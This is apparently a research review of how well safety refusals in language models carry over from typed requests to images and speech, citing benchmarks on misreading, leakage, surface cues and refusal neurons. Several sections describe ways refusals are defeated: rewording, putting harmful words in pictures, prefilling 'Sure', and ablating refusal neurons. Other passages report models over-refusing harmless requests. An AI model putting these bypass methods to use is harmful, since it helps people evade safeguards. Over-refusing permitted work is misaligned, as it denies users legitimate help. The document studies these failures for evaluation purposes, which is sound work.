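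But a narrow training set also had broad effects. About 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas, with no tools at all, improved behavior in the scenarios as much as some 85 million tokens of examples built to resemble them. The range of inputs in training and the range of inputs on which a model behaves well are therefore different quantities, and knowing that safety training contained few images does not settle how a model will treat images. (These tests scored the actions that a model chose for itself and not its refusal of users' requests, so they offer only an analogy for images and speech.)

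### The reason for refusing

Grounding is the hardest property to test. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of design as the experiment with stars and moons. It shows a model a series of choices by an imaginary user, in which a moral value and a stylistic preference always go together. The model must then predict what the user will choose when the value and the preference conflict.

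In one item, the user compares two AI tools for reviewing contracts. One adapts to its users and tries to minimize harm to the people involved, though it may leave past errors uncorrected. The other uses fixed methods and corrects its past errors. The user prefers the first, and makes the same kind of choice in all the other examples. A preference for avoiding harm over repairing errors and a preference for adaptive tools over fixed ones would explain these choices equally well. The test question reverses the pairing, so the tool that avoids harm has fixed methods and the tool that repairs errors is adaptive. A model that has learned the value (avoiding harm) will predict that the user chooses the first tool, and a model that has learned the style (adaptiveness) will predict the second.

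Across nine models, the newest from April 2025, the predictions followed the value only 30% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the models had picked up the style rather than merely being confused. Every model scored below chance, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Explicitly telling the models to go by the value raised the average to only 33%.

The model read 5, 20 or 40 choices in its prompt, then answered one question. The number of choices made almost no difference. The model's weights never changed, so the benchmark measures which feature a trained model picks out from examples in its prompt, while a claim about refusal concerns what the model learned in training. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the results reflect biases acquired in training, but they describe the method as a proxy. They also acknowledge that the perfect overlap between value and style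 is a worst case, and that the value is not always the reasonable basis for a prediction. A person who has seen someone choose adaptive tools 40 times might reasonably predict another adaptive tool.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, ran a comparable experiment with actual training. They trained two copies of a Llama base model on documents that explained the same set of cheese preferences. One copy's documents based the preferences on affordability, and the other's on attachment to American culture. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same conversations expressing those preferences. Afterward, the first preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The models had learned different values from the same conversations, depending on which documents they had trained on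 beforehand.

Refusal examples are ambiguous in the same way, but explanations seem to help. Kutasov and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving that way.

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) tests grounding more directly. It disables the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning, finds that safety performance holds up, and concludes that refusal relies on shallow heuristics. That conclusion confuses reasoning with having a reason to refuse. Recognizing that a request for a poison recipe is harmful may take no more reasoning than recognizing that a sentence is in French, and a refusal based on that recognition would still be grounded in harm.

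### Two imagined models

A model could be trained to refuse any request containing a word from a fixed list, such as "bomb" or "poison", so thoroughly that it would return to refusing from any point in a response, however the response began. It would have the greatest possible token depth, and its refusals might also survive further training. But its refusals would not be grounded in harm. It would refuse to explain how to make a bath bomb, and it would help with a fraud described in polite business language.

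A second model detects harmful requests in any language and any modality, and refuses them because they are harmful. But its refusal depends entirely on the first words of its response. If something makes it begin with "Sure", it goes on to give the full harmful answer. This model has broad coverage and good grounding but almost no token depth.

Real models show some of the same separation between token depth and coverage. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested two versions of Gemma 2 on harmful requests that had been automatically reworded to avoid refusals. One method of rewording succeeded 92% of the time against the ordinary version and 94% against the version with greater token depth. Making refusal persist further into the response did not improve its coverage of these rewordings.

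If both imagined models receive a harmful request as a picture of the typed words, the second model refuses, so its modality gap is zero despite its minimal token depth. The first model also refuses, provided that it can read the picture and that its list applies to the words it reads, so it has no gap either, even though it does not assess harm. A small gap on rendered text is therefore weak evidence of good grounding, just as a large gap is weak evidence of low token depth.

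### What a modality gap measures

If a model understands a request both as typed text and as an image or speech, but refuses only the typed version, this modality gap is a gap in the coverage of its refusals, whatever the cause.

To infer what refusal is based on from the gap between typed requests and their image or speech versions, one must also show that refusal depends on some feature that only the typed version has. That feature cannot simply be the typing. Safety training on text includes both harmless and harmful typed requests, so modality does not predict which ones to refuse. In the *Deep Value Benchmark*, by contrast, style predicted the right answer as well as the value did. Even a model that has learned to respond to harm may recognize it only through cues that it extracts reliably from text.

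Token depth could contribute to a gap if pictures or recordings change how a response begins. A model that receives a picture may start by describing it, and if refusal depends on the first few words, the description could take the place of the refusal. Researchers could test this by comparing how responses to matched pairs begin and checking whether starting the response with a refusal removes the gap. Durability matters only if the training that added images or speech also weakened refusal, in which case the finished model should usually refuse fewer typed requests than the text model it came from. To explain the gap by spread, researchers would need evidence that the few components responsible for refusal respond to typed requests but stay inactive when the same requests come as images or speech.

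## Whether the two versions are the same request and the model understands both

A difference in refusal between a typed request and its image or speech version is evidence about safety training only if the model received the same request both times and understood it both times. Misunderstanding can make safety training look weaker or stronger than it is. A model may help with a request because it missed the harmful part of a picture, or it may make out nothing and give a useless reply, which many scoring methods count as safe.

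### Competence and performance

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf define *competence* as a system's computational capacity to meet some standard under ideal conditions, and *performance* as how closely its behavior meets that standard in an experiment. Either can occur without the other, as when a student passes a test by cheating or fails it from nerves despite knowing the material. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily suspect language models of passing without competence but seldom consider that a competent model might fail, an error they call *auxiliary oversight*.

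They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a competent model fail, and each has a counterpart in tests with pictures. The first is an irrelevant task demand. Models often do better on grammar when researchers compare the probabilities a model gives to a correct and an incorrect sentence than when they ask it which sentence is correct. In a test of refusal, reading words from pixels is such a demand. The second is limited computation. A model can fail a problem when it answers at once but solve it when it writes out more steps first. Similarly, it might begin its answer before it has finished processing the text in a picture. The third is interference between processes in the network, which might happen if a tendency to describe pictures overrode the tendency to refuse when a picture contained a harmful request.

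A factor is auxiliary only if it is independent of the ability being tested. Poor reading is auxiliary, but it can't explain a missing refusal if the model reads the request correctly and can describe the harm that complying would cause.

The distinction also applies to apparent successes, so there are four possible outcomes for a harmful request.

| | The model refuses | The model does not refuse |
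|---|---|---|
| It understands the request | It may be responding to the harm | Its refusal training has failed |
| It does not understand the request | Something else caused the refusal, such as an unreadable picture | It gives a confused or irrelevant reply, which may pass as safe |

Most tests record only whether a model refuses. In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) also measured whether it understood the request. They gave ten models 2,902 first-person video clips, each with a harmful request from the person wearing the camera. In separate prompts, they asked each model what the person wanted to do, whether this could cause harm, and who would be harmed. They counted a model as understanding only if it identified the action and scored at least 3 out of 5 on the harm. Models often recognized a harm and helped anyway.

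A count of harmful answers doesn't show whether a model avoided them out of caution or because it misunderstood the request. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 30% of text-only prompts but only 8% of the multimodal versions, while Qwen VL Plus's rate rose from 32% to 45%. GPT-4o may have been more cautious with images, or it may have failed to work out the request from the image and text together. *Omni-SafetyBench* documents cases in which a judge rated a response as safe although the model had misunderstood the request.

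### How much of the gap misreading explains

*MMAligner*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports enough to estimate the effect of misreading. Its 972 pairs come from eight categories of MM-SafetyBench, a public set of harmful requests. The table gives the results for each model, including how often the open models engaged at least partly with requests they didn't refuse.

| Model | Refusal rate, text | Refusal rate, text with image | Gap in points | Unrefused answers that engaged with the request |
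|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 41.6% | 0.6% | 40.9 | 83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% | 26.3 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0% | 49.8% | 32.2 | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 27.0 | 95% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% | 26.0 | Not reported |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% | 22.1 | Not reported |

To remove misread requests from the comparison, let $q$ be the share of image requests that a model refuses. Let $u_r$ be the share of those refused requests that it understood, and $u_a$ the share it understood among the requests it did not refuse. Its refusal rate among understood image requests is

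$$R^* = \frac{q\,u_r}{q\,u_r + (1-q)\,u_a}.$$

For Qwen2.5-VL, $q$ is 0.498. If engaging with a request shows that the model understood it, $u_a$ is 0.977. Suppose also that the model understood every request it refused, so $u_r = 1$. Then

$$R^* = \frac{0.498}{0.498 + 0.502 \times 0.977} \approx 0.504.$$

Adjusting for misreading raises the refusal rate from 49.8% to 50.4%, so misreading explains about half a point of a 32-point gap. It would explain the whole gap if just 22% of the answers that weren't refusals engaged with the request.

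A stricter test excludes answers that only partly addressed the request, on the assumption that the model only partly read it. Complete answers made up 70% of Qwen2.5-VL's unrefused answers, which gives an adjusted refusal rate of 59%, still 23 points below its rate for typed requests. Only 25% of LLaVA-NeXT's unrefused answers were complete, so its refusal rate rises from 4% to 14%, compared with 30% for typed requests.

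The assumption that the model understood everything it refused is generous. The judge had instructions to count a reply as a refusal even if it only described the picture, and a model can describe a picture without noticing that it contains a request. If a fifth of Qwen2.5-VL's refusals were of this kind, the adjusted rate would be 45%. Correcting for this kind of misunderstanding makes the gap larger.

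Answers to harmless requests also suggest that these models could read the pictures. On 20 harmless image prompts, GPT-5.4-mini rated the correctness of Qwen2.5-VL's answers 9.9 out of 10 on average, and the lowest-scoring of the four models averaged 9.1.

One weakness of the data is that the engagement percentages match samples of only 118, 16, 86 and 84 answers, although each model left at least 480 requests unrefused. The small samples make little difference for Qwen2.5-VL, since an engagement rate of 90% would still give an adjusted refusal rate of only 52%.

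The other, more serious weakness is that Zhang and colleagues report a second set of refusal rates that conflicts with the first. It covers 772 of the same image requests and serves as a baseline for testing their defense. LLaVA refuses 25% of the 772, or about 196 requests, but only about six of the full 972, so something in the prompts, the sampling or the scoring must have differed. With the second set of rates, the gap between typed and image requests would be about 45 points for Qwen2.5-VL, 15 or 16 for LLaVA and Llama, and only 1 for LLaVA-NeXT. All four models still refuse typed requests more often, but the size of the gap is much less certain than it appears in the table.

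### Equal intent and equally explicit harm

Zhang and colleagues' two judge models found the same intent in nearly all of the harmful pairs. According to the published instructions, however, the judges were given only the typed part of the image version. In the published examples, that text refers to an activity shown in the picture without naming it, so the text alone doesn't show what the user wanted. The instructions also told the judges that one prompt was meant to be the counterpart of the other, and they may have relied on that statement.

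The models' answers are better evidence. If a model supplies what the typed version asked for, the image version must have conveyed the request. In one published example, the picture names the activity, installing hidden cameras in private spaces, and Qwen2.5-VL repeats the phrase correctly before it starts to help. LLaVA-NeXT responds to the same request by describing a security camera on a wall and then listing steps, and a reader cannot tell whether it registered that the cameras were to be hidden.

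Two requests with the same intent can differ in how plainly they show harm. Suppose a user types, "How do I get into my neighbor's apartment without her knowing?" The user could instead send a photograph of the door, with the neighbor's name on it, and ask how to open the door. A model has more reason to suspect harm in the typed version. The definition of equivalence that Broomfield and colleagues use would not necessarily exclude this pair, because it requires only that both versions fall on the same side of a line between safe and unsafe.

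Some of the requests in MM-SafetyBench may lie close to that line. In the run with 772 image requests, Qwen2.5-VL refused only 37% of the requests, but a safety classifier rated 86% of its responses as harmless. The classifier must therefore have rated at least three-quarters of the unrefused answers as harmless. It may have been too lenient, or the answers may have been too vague to be dangerous. But some of the requests may also be mild enough that making them slightly less explicit would reasonably change the decision to refuse.

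### Speech, where the words can stay the same

Speech avoids much of this difficulty, because a synthetic voice can read the typed request aloud word for word. Models can still misunderstand the speech, some more than others. *IHBench* (2026) tested voice agents on harmless tasks, giving models either recordings or transcripts. Six configurations of Google's Gemini had statistically equivalent results with both, to within 2 points. Nine configurations of open models did about 6 to 8 points worse with recordings than with transcripts.

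Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, scored safety only where the model had understood the request. They took 1,400 harmful requests, had one synthetic voice read them, and gave both the typed and spoken versions to Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-multimodal. A judge model decided whether each answer showed understanding of the request, then sorted those that did into refusals, harmless replies, risky replies with warnings, and plainly harmful replies.

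Phi-4 refused 50% of the spoken requests it understood, and Qwen2-Audio refused 46%. Most of the other answers were harmless, and only 10% and 11% of the total, respectively, were unsafe.

Both models were less safe with speech than with text, with a relative loss of safety of 22% for Phi-4 and 31% for Qwen2-Audio. The toxicity of their language was measured separately, and it was slightly higher for speech with Phi-4 and for text with Qwen2-Audio. These results support the view that speech weakens safety even when a model understands it, but the safety labels are uncertain. A team member who labeled a sample of responses without seeing the judge's decisions agreed with the judge on 96% of the comprehension labels but only 68% of the safety labels.

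*SpeechJBB* (2026) tests comprehension with harmless requests constructed in the same way as the harmful ones, and compares speech in one language with speech that mixes two. The models understood mixed speech less well. They carried out 56% of the harmless requests, down from 71%, and gave irrelevant or evasive replies to 17%, up from 5%. Worse comprehension alone should also have made harmful answers rarer, but they rose from 16% to 21%. The increase must therefore come from weaker refusal. The same reasoning would apply to a comparison of speech with text.

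### Harm that stays in the typed text

Researchers who put only part of a request into a picture have to choose which part. Downer, Craven and colleagues (2025) automated this choice in *Text2VLM* with a program that identifies the words that make a typed request harmful and moves them into a picture. They tested four open models on harmful requests about cyberattacks, medicine and hate speech, and on a control set of harmless questions.

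The models understood nearly all of the harmless questions as text but noticeably fewer when the key words were in a picture, so the conversion made the task harder. Among the harmful requests they understood, the models refused a smaller share when the key words were in a picture. The drop was largest for medical requests, which the models had mostly refused as text. For hate speech and one of the cyberattack sets, the models had refused few typed requests, so the refusal rate could not fall much.

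The measure of understanding has a flaw, though. Downer and colleagues counted a request as understood if the model either gave a relevant answer or refused. They detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm unable", which a model might also use to say it cannot read a picture. Such a reply would count as both understanding and refusing, making the gap look smaller than it is.

The conversion program also missed some harmful elements, which stayed in the typed text. A human check of 80 requests found at least one missed element in 20 of them. In those cases a model could recognize some of the harm without looking at the picture.

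Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSBench*, call this problem visual safety information leakage. Let $T$ be the typed text, $I$ the image and $J$ a judge that labels an input safe or unsafe. An unsafe pair leaks if

$$J(T, I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe},$$

meaning that the typed text is enough for the judge to reach the same verdict. Hu and colleagues applied this test to four widely used sets of image requests and found that almost every unsafe pair leaked. In one set, SafeBench, the judge labeled 54.8% of the pairs unsafe with the picture, and 54.4% of all pairs were unsafe both with it and without it. When GPT-4o acted as the judge, the difference was larger, but it never exceeded 5 points.

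Leakage makes models look better at handling pictures than they are, because they can refuse based on the typed words alone. It can also mislead researchers about which training works. After fine-tuning on typed examples only, the smaller LLaVA 1.5 model responded safely to almost all requests in one of the leaking sets. Hu and colleagues then built their own set of 2,241 requests, in which the typed question is harmful only when combined with the picture. The same fine-tuned model responded safely to 14% of these, while versions also trained on pictures responded safely to between 21% and 35%.

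However, the pictures do not explain all of the low scores on this set. To prevent leakage, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful questions, which made the harm harder to notice in any modality. They tested the effect of the pictures by replacing them with written captions in 200 requests. Safe responses rose from 16% to 22.5% for Qwen2-VL but fell from 17% to 11.5% for InternVL2.5. Even Llama 3.1, a text model, responded safely to only 33.5% of the captioned requests. Hu and colleagues conclude that models are safer with captions than with pictures, but most of the failures persisted when everything was text.

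Qwen2-VL scored highest, at 29.5%, when it received neither a picture nor a caption. The question alone was harmless, so the model could not have been responding to the harm in the original pair. It may have declined because the question referred to a missing picture.

Leakage narrows the gap in refusals between text and images, and making the harm less conspicuous widens it. Hu and colleagues consider MM-SafetyBench, the source of the pairs in the *MMAligner* experiments, less affected by leakage than the sets they examined. But they observe that most of its image requests refer to the picture in the same stock way, which doesn't appear in typed training examples. The typed wording therefore changes along with the modality, and either change could reduce refusals.

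### Controls for a sound comparison

Researchers can separate the effect of wording from the effect of modality by testing a third version of each request, which replaces the picture with a typed transcript of its words and leaves everything else unchanged. If the model refuses the original typed request but answers the transcript, the rewording is enough to defeat refusal. If it refuses the transcript but answers the picture, the refusal failed because the words were in a picture. Spoken requests don't need a third version if the audio is a word-for-word reading of the typed request.

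Attaching a picture can also affect refusal, even when the picture is blank. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached the same blank image to typed requests that sounded sensitive but were harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of them without the image and 63% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. On a set of harmful requests, the blank image reduced harmful answers by 5 to 18 points. An experiment that compares plain text with a meaningful picture may therefore understate the loss of refusal, because the presence of a picture can make the model more cautious. Researchers can measure this added caution separately by attaching a blank picture to the typed request, or a silent recording in the case of speech. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* goes further and combines each of eight image conditions with three types of typed query.

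Researchers should test comprehension separately, in its own conversation, because they can learn little from a refusal about what the model read. They can ask the model to transcribe the picture or recording and say what the user wants. They should also include harmless requests of the same length and format to measure how much the switch from text to images or speech impairs understanding, and whether the model has become less willing to refuse in general.

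Restricting the results to understood requests introduces a further bias. The requests a model can read from a picture may be shorter or blunter than the rest, and the model may refuse blunt requests more often in any form. A fair restriction keeps a pair only if the model understood both members. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a study of partly translated requests, did this and found that an effect of 5.3 points became 4.6 for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese. In a pilot, the same restriction had roughly halved another effect. The study uses such figures only to check the main result, because the translation itself affects which requests remain. Studies of images and speech should likewise report the full sample first.

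The judges should see the complete input, including the picture or recording, and rate whether the two versions have the same intent and how explicit the harm is in each. People should check a sample of these ratings. Researchers should record separately whether each answer refuses and whether it gives harmful help, since a vague reply may do neither.

Researchers should test all versions of a request in the same period and under the same settings. Zhang, Feng and colleagues collected each comparison in a single run because the commercial models they tested gave varying answers even on the setting meant to minimize randomness. They then compared the results request by request.

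## Which feature of the input refusal follows

If a model still refuses the typed version of a request but answers the image version under these controls, its refusals must depend on something the two versions do not share. Researchers usually call this a surface feature, a property of the input that can change while the meaning and harm of the request stay the same. The term covers several properties, which lead to different predictions.

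### Four hypotheses

Refusal could follow the *input channel*, if the model learned to refuse typed requests but not those that come through the image encoder. It could follow the *words*, so that the model refuses any harmful request it can read or hear. It could follow *typical cues* that often appeared in harmful training examples, such as the word "bomb" or a picture of a gun. Or it could follow the *harm of the whole request*, judged from everything the user sent.

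The whole request matters most when neither part of it looks harmful on its own. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, give the example of a user who feels cold and asks for the warmest spot to put their hands, attaching a picture of an open fire. A model can detect the danger only by combining the question with the picture.

| Refusal follows | Harmful request, typed | Same request as rendered text, neutral question | Harmful photograph, neutral question | Harmless picture and question, harmful together |
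|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input channel | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Words | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Typical cues | Refuses if the wording is typical | Refuses if the wording is typical | Refuses if the objects are typical | Answers |
| Harm of the whole request | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses if an answer would do harm | Refuses |

Harmless requests with alarming words, such as "How do I kill a frozen program?", help show whether refusal follows words or cues, because only a model that follows cues should refuse them. A real model may use several of these features at once, and the evidence can then show only how much each contributes.

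### Harmful words in a picture

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* tests all of these cases except the last. The study, by researchers at SB Intuitions in Tokyo, tested ten open models on VISAFE-EVAL, a set of 472 harmful requests in 24 versions each. Each version combines one of eight image conditions with one of three kinds of typed question. The image conditions were no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful scene, and the request itself in print, in handwriting or as a poster. The typed question was the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, or a fixed, neutral question about the activity in the image. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a refusal.

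The table gives refusal rates for the harmful request typed without an image, and for printed requests and harmful scenes paired with the neutral question. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Typed request | Rendered request, neutral question | Harmful scene, neutral question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 72.3% | 56.3% |
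| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 95.1% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 93.9% | 50.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 87.1% | 55.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% | 10.4% |

Refusal rates for rendered text range from 62% to 100%, but they would be near zero if refusal followed the input channel. In seven of the ten models, the rate for rendered text is within 5 points of the rate for typed text, and in the other three the gap is 12 to 18 points. Gemma-4-31B refused rendered requests more often than typed ones.

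In this comparison, the rendered version changes the channel but also adds an image and a typed question, so a fairer baseline is the typed request with a blank image attached. The same seven models are still within 5 points of this baseline. The gap for Qwen2.5-VL-7B shrinks from 12 points to 6, but the gap for Qwen3-VL-2B grows from 13 to 23 because that model refuses typed requests more often when any image is present.

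The choice of requests also affects the result. The researchers started with 992 suitable requests and kept only those that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. This guaranteed an average refusal rate of at least 80% for typed text, and the actual rate was 93%. If some of those refusals happened by chance, the selection makes the gap look larger than it is. But it also makes the gap look smaller by removing milder requests, where a change of form is most likely to change the decision. The results show that models reliably refuse rendered versions of requests that are plainly harmful as text, but not how they treat less obvious ones.

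### Pictures that show harm

All ten models refused harmful scenes less often than rendered text, by an average of 22 points. The researchers conclude that refusal follows words, which would explain the gap.

However, the scenes do not restate the requests. MM-SafetyBench supplied 370 of the scenes, and the researchers generated the other 102 with an image model. A picture of a person at a laptop may illustrate a request for help with fraud, but a neutral question about the picture is not such a request. A model that judged the whole request could reasonably answer some of these questions. The large differences between models are also hard to explain by words alone. Qwen3.5-9B refused 93% of the scenes, none of which relied on a typed harmful request, while the version that reasons before answering refused 51%.

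The models refused between 4% and 42% of the unrelated harmless questions when a harmful scene was attached, and between 2% and 37% when an ordinary photograph was attached. The average difference was only 4 percentage points. Some models will apparently refuse a question that has nothing to do with the picture, whatever the picture shows.

Rendered requests had a larger effect. In eight of the ten models, harmless questions drew 10 to 46 points more refusals with a rendered harmful request attached than with an ordinary photograph. The harmful words were enough to cause a refusal even though the typed question asked for something else. (A cautious model might treat the words in the picture as a further request, so not all of these refusals are mistakes.)

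Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, refused every rendered request when the typed question was about the activity in the image. When the question was unrelated, it refused 10.6% of the time, about the same as with an ordinary photograph (10.8%). Its refusals depended on what the user asked it to do with the words in the image, as they would if refusal followed the whole request.

### An attached image and the threshold for refusing

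Few of these models ignore harmful words in pictures, but the input channel still affects refusals. Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that a blank image made Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two of the three other commercial models they tested refuse harmless but sensitive requests more often. Refusals of these requests rose by 23 to 51 points in the three affected models, while refusals of entirely neutral instructions rose by no more than 2 points in three of the four models tested. The image mainly lowered the threshold at which a sensitive topic led to a refusal.

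Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54% of a set of sensitive but harmless requests without an image, and 73%, 76% and 86% with progressively larger blank images. The length of the input was not the cause, because adding as many tokens of harmless filler as the images took up did not push refusals above 54%. If people attach images more often when they want something harmful, an attachment is weak evidence about the request and could be a good reason to refuse more often. But that would not justify the effect of image size, since the size of a blank image carries no information about the user's purpose.

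Three open models did not show this increase, and two others showed a decrease. Where the increase occurs, it makes models more cautious with images, so it can't explain why a model would refuse a typed request but answer the image version.

### Alarming words and objects

The evidence that models react to typical cues comes mainly from harmless text. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reviews several test sets in which models refuse safe requests because they contain unsafe-looking words. Training can produce this reaction directly. In *Refuse without Refusal*, researchers took 256 harmful training requests and chose five risky keywords, including "drug". In each of five training runs, only the answers to requests with one of the keywords, about 51 of them, contained a statement of refusal. The other answers gave only reasons for declining. The researchers then tested harmless requests containing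 each keyword and concluded that the association between refusal statements and particular words affects needless refusals.

The cue for refusal does not have to be alarming. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) defines a refusal trigger as the wording left in a harmful training example once the parts that directly express harm are removed. In the models' internal representations, harmless requests they refused were closer to these triggers than harmless requests they answered. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that safety training teaches models to associate refusal with everything the harmful examples have in common.

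Still, cues seem to explain refusals of harmless requests better than refusals of harmful ones. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a test that varied harm and wording separately in typed requests. One model refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words, but it refused 59% of harmless requests with such words and 8% without them. A model that relied only on cues would have answered some of the harmful requests that lacked alarming words.

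The evidence is less clear for pictures. In *SAVeS*, Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem (2026) gave models instructions that are safe in one scene and dangerous in another. For example, putting the items on a counter into a jar is safe if they are candy but dangerous if they are laundry detergent pods. They then used visual markers and typed hints to draw the models' attention to parts of the scene, without changing the hazard. The models' decisions shifted substantially. Some cues helped them detect a real danger, and others led them to refuse over dangers that did not exist.

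Hinojosa and colleagues infer that the models rely on learned associations rather than an understanding of the scene. The needless refusals support this. The improvements are weaker evidence, because a person who overlooks a hazard may also notice it once someone points it out. Their scoring usefully distinguishes refusing a dangerous instruction from refusing it while naming the actual hazard. A model that refuses because of an imaginary danger gets the right result, but its refusal doesn't depend on the actual harm.

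### The neurons behind refusal

If pictures and text led to refusal through separate mechanisms, safety training on text might not change the mechanism for pictures. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* looks for such mechanisms among individual *neurons*, each of which produces one number at a layer of the language backbone.

The search had several steps:

1. A simple classifier picked out neurons whose activity differed between harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. This reduced about a million candidates per model to roughly 2,000.
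2. The researchers tested the 500 highest-ranked neurons one at a time. They replaced the neuron's activity with its average on harmless requests and measured how far the probability of opening with a refusal fell.
3. They kept a neuron if the fall was significantly larger than for 300 control neurons.
4. They held the neurons they had found at their harmless averages and repeated the search twice, because other neurons can take over when one stops contributing.

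For typed requests, the search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. The researchers ablated these neurons together by holding each at its average value on harmless requests. Refusal of typed harmful requests in VISAFE-EVAL fell by 43 points on average across the eight image conditions, with drops ranging from 8 points in Qwen3.5-9B to 87 in Qwen3-VL-2B. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed in the seven models tested.

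The same search with harmful pictures found zero to nine neurons per model, 40 in total across the ten models. Ablating them reduced refusal by 3 to 40 points on pictures like those used in the search, but the effect did not carry over to other pictures. On the harmful scenes in VISAFE-EVAL, the change in refusal ranged from a drop of 7 points to a rise of 24.

Ablating the neurons found with *text* made nine of the ten models refuse fewer pictures of harmful scenes when asked the neutral question, and lowered refusal by 20 points on average across all ten. The exception, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, had refused only 10% of these pictures before ablation. So these models refuse pictures partly through the components they use to refuse text.

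This finding counts against a strict separation of channels, but it is compatible with the other three hypotheses. The shared neurons could carry a judgment computed elsewhere in the network from individual words, typical objects or the whole request. In some models they may not carry that judgment at all. In Qwen3.5-9B, ablation reduced refusals, as judged by GPT-4o, only about a tenth as much as it reduced stock phrases such as "I cannot", so it mostly changed how the model phrased its refusals.

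The researchers also removed whole directions from the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Removing five directions lowered refusals of text by 5 points, and removing 50 lowered them by 6. For pictures, the drops were 33 and 53 points. The researchers take this as evidence that text safety lies in about five directions and visual safety in at least 50. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because a drop of 5 points leaves nearly all refusals of text in place, so the method may have missed most of what produces them. Removing 50 random directions also lowered refusals of pictures by 25 points, a much larger effect than on text.

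The researchers acknowledge four limits. They intervened only in the language backbone, so they cannot tell whether the many directions for pictures reflect safety or the variety of pictures. They also did not examine the image encoder or the connecting layer. One dataset supplied 82.5% of the harmful pictures used in the search. The behavioral results apply only to requests that most models refuse as text. A single judge model scored all the answers, though this matters less for comparisons within one model because the same judge scored both sides.

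### Harm that appears only in combination

A model could pass every test in VISAFE-EVAL by reading words and recognizing typical scenes. To find out whether a model refuses because the request as a whole is harmful, researchers need harmless pictures and questions that become harmful when combined.

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a test set from Apple, contains 8,187 pairs of real photographs and questions. Human annotators separately labeled each photograph, question and combination as safe, borderline or unsafe. Models then had to apply the same labels to the combinations. Their accuracy was about 90% when the photograph, the question and the combination were all unsafe. When only the combination was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55% in the five models compared in detail.

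The size of this drop is uncertain because the annotation counts imply that only about 40 pairs consist of a safe photograph and a safe question that are unsafe together. Each model's accuracy therefore has a margin of error of roughly 15 points. A broader result supports the finding. In 34% of all errors on combinations, the model had labeled both the photograph and the question correctly but failed to put them together. Some of these errors concern borderline cases rather than overlooked harm.

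*VLSU* mostly measures whether models can classify harm, so these errors are failures of understanding and are weak evidence about refusal training. Palaskar and colleagues measured refusal itself in only two models. When the instruction stressed harmlessness, Gemini 1.5 refused 91% of unsafe combinations and 35% of safe ones. When it stressed helpfulness, the model refused 54% and 5%. The corresponding values of $d'$, which measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, are 1.72 and 1.78. Changing the instruction moved the model's threshold for refusing but barely changed its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

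*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on requests whose harm depends on both the picture and the question, and the models handled between 36% and 70% of them safely. It also tested 13 of the models on text versions, in which Gemini had rewritten each picture and question as a single sentence with the same meaning. Twelve of the 13 did better with the text, but on average the share of unsafe responses fell only from 49% to 42%. About six-sevenths of the failures therefore remained without a picture. The exact share is uncertain because the rewriting may have made the harm more or less explicit in some cases.

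A high score on such tests does not always mean that a model's refusals follow harm. Qwen3-VL-8B had the best safety score in *CSR-Bench*, at 70%, but it properly answered only 63% of harmless requests with sensitive wording, the lowest share of any model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 67% on safety and 93% on the harmless requests. These figures correspond to a $d'$ of about 0.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B and about 1.9 for Gemini 3 Pro. Much of Qwen3-VL-8B's safety score seems to come from a general readiness to refuse.

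### Training a model to refuse combinations

*Compositional Unalignment*, from November 2026, examines whether training can make models refuse based on the combined harm of an input's parts. Lee and colleagues tested two older models on SIUO, a set of 167 pairs in which each part is harmless alone. Qwen2.5-VL-7B responded safely to 26% and LLaVA 1.5 to 13%. A response can be safe without being a refusal. In the fire example, a good answer warns the user and suggests a blanket or a heater.

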